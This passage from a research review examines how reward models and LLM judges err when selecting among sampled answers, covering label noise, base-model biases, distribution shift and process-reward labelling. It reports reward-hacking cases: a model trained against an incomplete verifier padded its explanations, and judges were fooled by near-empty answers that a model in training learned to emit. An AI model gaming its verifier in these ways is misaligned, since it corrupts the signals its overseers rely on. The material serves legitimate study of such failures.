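The age of the main reward model does not fully explain these results. On GSM8K, accuracy also rose and then fell as the number of samples grew with two newer Skywork reward models, which have 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Both did worse than the OpenAssistant model. Huang and colleagues, whose error bounds appear in the previous section, had earlier reported a similar rise and fall.

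In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions was long and wrong, and it did not give its answer in the required format. For another problem, a short, correct solution in the right format ranked 976th. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from bad formatting rather than worse reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard was also low, which makes those results less informative about stronger generators.

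On programming problems, selection can do harm from the second candidate onwards. Gui and colleagues analysed a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four generators, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and the short programming tasks of MBPP+. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five task sets, which gives 65 combinations. In six of these, the answers in the top eighth of the score range were worse than the average answer, and all six were on MBPP+. Four of the six showed clear losses:

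| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

With the last three, a program chosen at random was better on average than the highest-scoring of 32. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The losses also depended on which generator wrote the programs. On the other four task sets, the top-scoring eighth of samples was no worse than average for any of the 13 reward models, so a reward model that is harmful on code can be useful elsewhere.

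The format of the reward model's input can also cause a decline. Gui and colleagues removed the question from the input to Tulu-3 8B, a reward model, and gave it only the answer. On MATH-500, accuracy then peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256. When they replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the usual chat layout, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, within the margin of error. The question was missing in both cases, so the unfamiliar layout probably contributed to the larger fall.

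### Plateaus

As the number of samples grows, accuracy often levels off without clearly falling. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On one mathematics question, Qwen2.5-3B was right in 30% of single attempts. Selecting answers with the reward model ArmoRM raised accuracy, but it stayed below 80% even with many samples, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped.

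Such cases are common at moderate N. Best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from the same test. Repeating the procedure on one of these questions with 64 new candidates could easily change the result from right to wrong. Average accuracy can also be flat because accuracy is still rising on some questions and falling on others.

The generator affects where the plateau begins. According to *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), accuracy levelled off at small N with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, whichever of the tested methods scored the answers. With a weaker generator, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy kept increasing. A weak generator often produces no correct answer among the first few candidates, so additional candidates raise pass@N and give the reward model more correct answers to select. A strong generator has usually produced a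 correct answer early on, after which accuracy depends mostly on the ranking. An early plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is poor.

Yano and colleagues tested the largest samples, simulating selection from their pools of 10,000 answers per problem in competition and school mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. As pass@N climbed rapidly, selection accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. It fell especially often with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, even though all six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. The generators were older models, such as Pythia-12B and Llama 3 8B, so the exact curves may not apply to current ones.

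### Continued gains

With stronger reward models and a few hundred candidates, accuracy on mathematics often does not fall measurably. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K from Qwen2.5-7B and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer in the normal way, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline with any of them on either benchmark. On MATH-500, accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was highest at 256 samples, the largest number tested. With Tulu-3 8B, it was highest at 64 samples and half a point lower at 256. The uncertainty interval for that difference runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.2, so a small decline remains possible.

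These results do not contradict the declines that Yu and colleagues found on the same two test sets. Yu and colleagues used much smaller Skywork models and a weaker generator, and they sampled twice as many candidates. With so many differences between the two studies, we cannot tell which difference matters most.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N, but they used only 16 candidates per prompt, too few to reveal a peak in quality like the one Cobbe and colleagues found at 400.

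Quality can also rise throughout and still fall short of what a perfect verifier would achieve. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used deliberately inaccurate physics simulations to select a robot's actions in 60 simulated tasks. The rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulation. Results got worse on some tasks, such as handing over a soda, where completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. However, the researchers chose these tasks to illustrate declines, and each figure comes from only ten attempts.

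## How training gives reward models their errors

Reward models built for the same job can fail on different answers, as the thirteen tested on MBPP+ did. This is partly because of how developers make them. The first errors come from the labels, and each later choice developers make can add more.

### Labels on which people disagree

A comparison usually records one person's choice between two answers, and another person often chooses differently. HH-RLHF is an early public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Its researchers and the annotators they hired agreed 63% of the time, about the rate expected if two raters each independently picked the better answer 75% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants compared answers in the same way, and their choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would match 50%.

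The participants also had to justify each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". A plausible written justification is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, though 91% is not an error rate for labels, since labelling companies don't swap answers.

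*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by noise, such as inattention and unclear instructions, from real differences of opinion, which are not errors. Clearer instructions reduce the noise. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images, three experts judged whether each answer was correct, and new instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 61% to 75%. Three independent experts would agree unanimously 75% of the time if each were wrong about 9% of the time.

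Clearer instructions cannot remove real differences of opinion among annotators, and best-of-N exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, Bradley–Terry training scores the brief answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Best-of-N selects the highest score regardless of the margin, so it always picks the brief answer over the detailed one.

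Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, partly because of filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five ratings per pair, with specialists for science and programming, and reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it calculated this after keeping only the three ratings that agreed most for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three that agreed most would produce perfect agreement. Filtering probably improves the labels, but it also removes close comparisons, which reward models often have to make.

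Estimates of label error vary just as widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged suspect labels on 3.6% of the comparisons in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series, and on 47.8% of those in SHP, which comes from online forums. These figures depend on the flagging method. If 48% of SHP's labels were really wrong, they would contain almost no information about which response is better.

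### Hard answers and labels from language models

On difficult questions, annotators may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) curated millions of public comparisons, and its trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair they judged. For some prompts, people without specialist knowledge could not easily tell which answer was better.

Language models can help with such checks, but they do worse on their own. The project relabelled a set of human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

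| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators were allowed to use search engines and language models, so the table shows how closely each method matches their annotations, which may be wrong.

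Labels from language models also contain consistent errors. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on these labels can learn the same preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports strong biases that differed between language models.

High agreement between language models is weak evidence that their labels are correct when one label is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether the source documents supported each answer, and they agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time.

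Software bugs can also introduce errors into training data. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, an answer that should win with probability P wins in the data with probability e + (1 − 2e)P. With P = 90% and e = 20%, this is 74%, and the reward model learns a score difference of 1.05 points instead of 2.20. With unlimited data, random errors therefore shrink the differences between scores but don't change the ranking or the answer that best-of-N selects. With limited data, chance can more easily reverse these smaller differences.

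Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping up to half of the preference labels. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average margin by which an 86-million-parameter model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, while it took 33% to halve the margin for a 2-billion-parameter model. With 10% flipped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though the ranking reversed in 11% of the pairs. Nearly half of these reversals must therefore have corrected a wrong ranking.

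Wu then used the corrupted reward models to select from up to 64 answers, treating the scores of a model trained on the unflipped labels as true quality. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model's own score for the selected answer kept rising as the number of answers increased. Because the model trained on unflipped labels has errors of its own, this test measures a loss of agreement with that model more directly than a loss of quality.

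The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. For the smaller model, flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads changed the order of 40% of test pairs, while flipping the 30% with the largest leads changed the order of 23%. Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with random flips may understate the harm. But this experiment mislabels every close pair, which real annotators don't do.

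Careful labelling can improve a reward model more than adding data does. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Several scoring functions fit the same comparisons

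Even perfect labels do not fully determine the scores. Comparisons leave the average score for each prompt undetermined, which is harmless for best-of-N. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem, which is that scoring functions that rank answers differently can fit the same data equally well. A feature that merely accompanied good answers can then be indistinguishable from quality, and more data of the same kind does not help.

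For example, suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct and tidy, and the rejected answer is wrong and untidy. The reward model adds *a* points for correctness and *b* points for tidiness. The chosen answer then scores *a* + *b* points higher in every pair, so the training loss depends only on the sum. The three versions below all have a loss of 0.018, but they differ in how they rank a correct, untidy candidate against a wrong, tidy one.

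| a | b | Score of correct, untidy answer | Score of wrong, tidy answer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Correct |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Wrong |

The version that training produces depends on the hidden state, the list of numbers the language model uses internally to represent a prompt and answer. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, starting from zero, each update changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength in the hidden state. The feature's effect on the score is its weight times its strength, so the effect is proportional to the square of the strength. If the hidden state represents tidiness three times as strongly as correctness, tidiness has nine times the effect, as in the last row of the table.

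Only pairs that separate correctness from tidiness, such as a correct, untidy answer preferred to a wrong, tidy one, can correct this. Contradictory labels may make it worse. In early tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on text format instead of content. *Skywork-Reward-V2* leaves this finding out of its main results because it had not been studied enough, but it is plausible, because opposite labels cancel out what a model would learn about content.

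### What remains of the base model

The hidden state comes from the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the base model affects the finished scores in ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, not just those a generator happens to produce.

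The researchers then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). On 27 positively worded questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as those about "the worst thing ever", so it reflects the meaning of the answers and not just how common the words are. The group's earlier work included two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love".

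The researchers found the same pattern in the log probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. To compare the full vocabularies, they treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, then log(q/p) measures how strongly a reward would have to favour that token to turn Gemma into Llama. The ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

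score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest in the shared vocabulary, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, and the gap generally widened with model size.

More preference data reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000. But Qwen-based reward models still differed from the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after 100,000, and two reward models from other developers showed a large gap after more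 than 630,000. Those developers used an extra training term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

There is no correct answer to "the greatest thing ever", so these differences are not errors in the usual sense, but they show that the base model influences the ranking where the comparisons give little guidance. In the main experiments, the reward models ranked single words, so the results do not establish how often the base model changes which full-length answer is selected.

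### A language model as its own reward model

Developers can also avoid adding a scoring layer. If π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability before training, the score is

score = β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where β is a constant. Any language model fine-tuned from another defines such an implicit reward model. It can use the same base model, comparisons and loss as a reward model with a separate scoring layer, yet it usually ranks new answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested two explanations.

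An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them does not make its task harder. It can provably score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = β, this factor is 2.7. A model that initially writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts can therefore become a perfect verifier while still writing one fewer than three times in a billion.

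An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model produced no valid routes, yet it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the model with a separate scoring layer.

Razin and colleagues support the explanation that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words of an answer. In a reward model with a separate scoring layer, raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar hidden states, which often have similar meanings. Training an implicit reward model raises the probability of particular tokens. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, this can lower the scores of other tokens that mean the same thing.

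The researchers trained reward models with a separate scoring layer and implicit reward models to prefer a few answers expressing agreement over a few expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases of those answers. The models with a separate scoring layer ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected by chance, so training had led them to score the paraphrased disagreements above the paraphrased agreements.

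This test was deliberately extreme, but the pattern also appeared with ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models with a separate scoring layer were generally more accurate than implicit models when the answers had been paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better.

### Step labels that measure the chance of success

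Step labels from people are expensive, so developers of process reward models often label a step by checking whether continuations from it reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step and labelled the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

This label can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the language model notices it and recovers in 20% of continuations. The step is labelled correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. On a very hard problem, continuations from a correct step may succeed only 5% of the time. All eight then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step is labelled incorrect. Requiring more of the eight to succeed would reduce the first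 error but increase the second. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every stricter rule gave worse results.

They compared reward models trained on three kinds of step label. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, and its F1 score combines performance on both tasks. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven sets of mostly mathematical problems.

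| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though it had less than a third of the data. The one trained on labels from continuations did especially poorly on olympiad problems, where it recognised only 41% of fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the one trained on the judge's labels.

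The order reverses for best-of-8, though the differences are small and all three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 accuracy counts only the final answer, and the generator often reached a right answer through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A reward model that penalises these steps may therefore reject solutions that count as correct. The chance of success is reasonable to estimate when only the final answer matters, but the labels do more harm when the reasoning has to be sound, as in a proof.

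The kind of label also affects how an operator should combine the step scores. If each score is the chance of eventual success and four steps each score 0.5, the solution has a 50% chance of success, but multiplying the scores gives about 6%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for reward models trained on continuations, and the product or the lowest score worked best for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

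To reduce label errors, "The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" kept only solutions for which sampled continuations and a language model judge gave the same location for the first error. About 40% of the data remained, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered dataset, had an F1 score of 73.5 for finding errors, and using it to select answers beat majority voting on all seven problem sets.

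Agrawal and colleagues found that that model still accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, another test of step-by-step judgement. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a single mistake makes a solution wrong. A classifier trained on such data starts from odds of 2.7 to 1 that a step is correct. Even if the text of a step is twice as typical of wrong steps as of correct ones, the step is still 58% likely to be correct, which is enough to pass a 50% threshold.

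The imbalance alone mainly affects thresholds, since it raises the scores of good and bad steps alike. To improve the ranking as well, Agrawal and colleagues developed PRISM, a training method that compares a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. It creates extra incorrect examples by moving a later step of the solution too early. Such a step may be true and relevant, but it does not yet follow from the steps before it. Training begins with easier comparisons and moves to harder ones.

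PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which limits how well accept-or-reject checking can work, rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. PRISM had the better trade-off between the two errors across thresholds, so it did more than a stricter threshold would have done. With score-weighted voting, it also improved selection among finished solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The gains were largest with a Llama generator, whose solutions differed more from the training data. The mathematics test used only 100 problems from MATH-500.

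### Checking the wrong thing

A verifier can also apply its criterion perfectly and still rank answers badly if the criterion omits something important. Measuring this requires a task where the true quality of each answer is known exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The verifier ranks explanations of these decisions. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

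The true score is highest when an explanation cites all the features that determine the decision and no others. If three features determine the decision, an explanation that cites only those three scores 1, and one that also cites five irrelevant features scores 0.55. The researchers then degraded the verifier in various ways and measured the selection error, which is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half an error.

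| Verifier | Average difference from true score | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Checks that the relevant features are cited | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.156 | 0.143 |
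| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.271 | 0.308 |
| Lacks one important access rule | 0.057 | 0.042 |

Checking only the decision did no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. This result applies because the true score here depends on the reasons given for the decision. If an operator cares only about the final answer, checking that answer is the right test.

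The second and third verifiers do not penalize irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites all ten features always gets full marks. The third verifier's scores are closer to the truth on average than those of the verifier that misreads 15% of features, but it ranks almost as many pairs of explanations in the wrong order. The verifier with a missing access rule is wrong about the decision in 10% of situations but rarely ranks a pair wrongly.

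These rates depend on the test explanations, which the researchers constructed to range from accurate to irrelevant. A real generator might write padded explanations more or less often than they appear in the test set. A language model judge, tested on a separate set of access rules, had a selection error of 0.090, lower than any of the three incomplete checks.

When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against the second verifier, the model's explanations cited more and more features. In one run, the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 while the verifier's score reached 0.94. Best-of-N cannot cause this padding because it does not train the generator, but if some candidates are already padded, this verifier scores them at least as highly as the accurate ones.

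## Errors on answers unlike the training data

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons from its own dataset that they kept out of training. These pairs have the same kinds of prompt, the same generators and the same annotators as the training pairs. High accuracy on them shows that the reward model has learned the dataset, but the candidates it later ranks may be different. This difference, called distribution shift, can arise in four ways:

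- A different generator writes the candidates, with its own style and its own mistakes.
- The prompts concern other subjects, or are harder.
- The wording or format changes while the meaning stays the same.
- Selection favours answers with extreme scores, which may be rare in the training data even if nothing else has changed.

Suppose all the training solutions come from a generator that often miscalculates but never misreads the question. A reward model can then do well on held-out pairs by checking only the arithmetic. If another generator misreads a question but calculates correctly, such a reward model will give the wrong solution a high score.

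### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, in every combination, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected an answer without seeing the correct answer.

The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as the generator got stronger, but the false positive rate rose much more. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems probably do not explain the increase, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and false positive rates showed no clear trend with difficulty.

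A more likely explanation is that strong generators make fewer obvious mistakes. Another language model checked the solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in those from stronger generators. When a strong generator misses a case early in a solution, the rest tends to be consistent with that mistake.

The verifiers were general language models, not trained reward models, so the results may reflect how hard the errors are to spot more than how unfamiliar the answers are. Either way, an operator who has measured a verifier's false positive rate on one generator's answers cannot assume the same rate for another's.

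A stronger generator can even make the accepted answers less reliable, as in this invented example:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average candidates until one passes | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Before checking, the stronger generator's odds of being right are 2.3 times the weaker generator's. But the verifier accepts the stronger generator's wrong answers four times as often, so the highest accuracy it can reach through selection is lower. Its accepted answers would be more reliable than the weaker generator's if the verifier accepted fewer than 11.7% of its wrong answers.

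In Stroebl and colleagues' study of unit tests, programs that passed were more often wrong if they came from weaker models. The stronger models' higher accuracy outweighed any increase in the share of their wrong programs that passed.

Over whole datasets in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, filtering typically closed 30–50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards.

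### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

A verifier can work better on answers that are less familiar to it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 37 models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. It found the largest gains when the generator and verifier came from different families. In a set of 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

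A reward model needs training answers that resemble the candidates to learn what the candidates' mistakes look like. But a language model is likely to miss mistakes it would make itself.

Training in reasoning made two generations of Qwen models better at checking answers from other model families, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that models trained this way already check their work while writing, so a second check by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

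Scores can remain reliable on answers from a new generator. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its developers calibrated it on answers from four language models, then used it unchanged to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for another judge built on the same language model. The average score never exceeded the generator's accuracy, even as training changed its answers. But these averages are weak evidence about the accuracy of the highest scores, which matter most for best-of-N.

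### New subjects and harder questions

Much of the training data for process reward models comes from mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested several mathematics-trained models on 2,059 college-level questions in 14 subjects. According to Liu and colleagues, the models generalised to physics and chemistry but did significantly worse in subjects further from mathematics, such as psychology and history.

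Reward models for general use also vary by subject. *GPRM* (2026) reports their accuracy on PPE, a benchmark of answers with known correctness, where random choice between a correct and an incorrect answer would score 0.50:

| Reward model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Graduate science | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
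| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

InternLM2-7B ranks mathematics answers better than Nemotron-340B, but it scores wrong programs above correct ones more than half the time. This fits the losses Gui and colleagues measured when these two models selected programs. The low scores on graduate science are weaker evidence of distribution shift, because those questions are also harder.

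Conclusions about which type of reward model works best may not carry over from mathematics to other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared outcome and process reward models, each in a version that outputs only a score and a version that first writes out its reasoning. In mathematics, score-only process models beat score-only outcome models, and models that wrote out their reasoning did better still. Across 14 subjects, with training data from all of them, the two score-only types were about equal. Outcome models that wrote out their reasoning did best overall, but process models that wrote out theirs were not competitive.

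Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of these process models partly to long solutions. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, a flawless 10-step solution has an 82% chance of passing, but a flawless 50-step solution has only a 36% chance. A verifier that stops at the first mistake also rejects solutions that later correct that mistake.

The researchers' data filter also caused a distribution shift. They kept a training example for these process models only if a language model's verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. This changed the mix of solution lengths, so the training solutions no longer resembled those the models later judged.

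*ContextPRM* (2025) proposes training process reward models to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, instead of relying on knowledge of one subject. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics. This approach may work less well with strong generators, whose wrong solutions are often coherent.

Harder questions mainly make verifiers reject more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections followed a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Reward models trained on easy problems can still be useful on harder ones. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, weighted voting with such a model beat majority voting by 8–10%.

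Accuracy can also change between datasets for the same kind of task. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on human or AI preference labels, then used their judgements to train larger ones. They tested both on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was 0.3 points more accurate than its smaller teacher on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, but 2.6 points less accurate on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

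That model had already been trained with the paper's remedy, which penalises changes to the base model's hidden states. The remedy helped in many other cases, and in one it raised the larger model's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Not every loss of accuracy in these tests is an error, because the datasets' annotators followed different instructions and may have had different preferences.

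### Changed wording and format

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of wording alone by altering the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its 28 transformations are meant to preserve the meaning, or at least which answer is better. Some put the text into a template, for example by adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety.

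All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the test pairs were changed, and in many cases they did worse than chance. The drops were usually larger for deliberately misleading changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a wrong one. Among the seven reward models that output only a score, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

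In all of the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct solution gave its final answer in a box, while the wrong one gave it under a heading. One transformation swapped the two formats, which reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. A reward model can therefore do well on such pairs partly by recognising the format, and then fail when a generator's correct solutions are formatted differently.

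As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss was

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where α, usually 10, sets the weight of the second term. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
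|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy on altered text in every category, even for transformations quite unlike paraphrasing. But it also lowered accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, which the training data did not specifically cover, it lowered accuracy on the altered text as well.

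The paraphrase-trained model also chose better answers in best-of-64, according to a language model judge. But the judge, Llama 3 70B, had written the training paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. The test pairs are also an imperfect guide to selection, because most transformations changed both answers in the same way. In best-of-N, a change in format matters most when it affects only some candidates.

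### Near-empty answers

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a language model in training began to produce only short opening phrases, which its judge marked as correct. They tested judges on ten near-empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that normally introduces a solution. The judges also received a reference answer, so they only had to check whether the response matched it.

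On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on average, but each accepted the most successful response 3–4% of the time. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%, far less than Qwen2.5-72B. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably reduce these errors.

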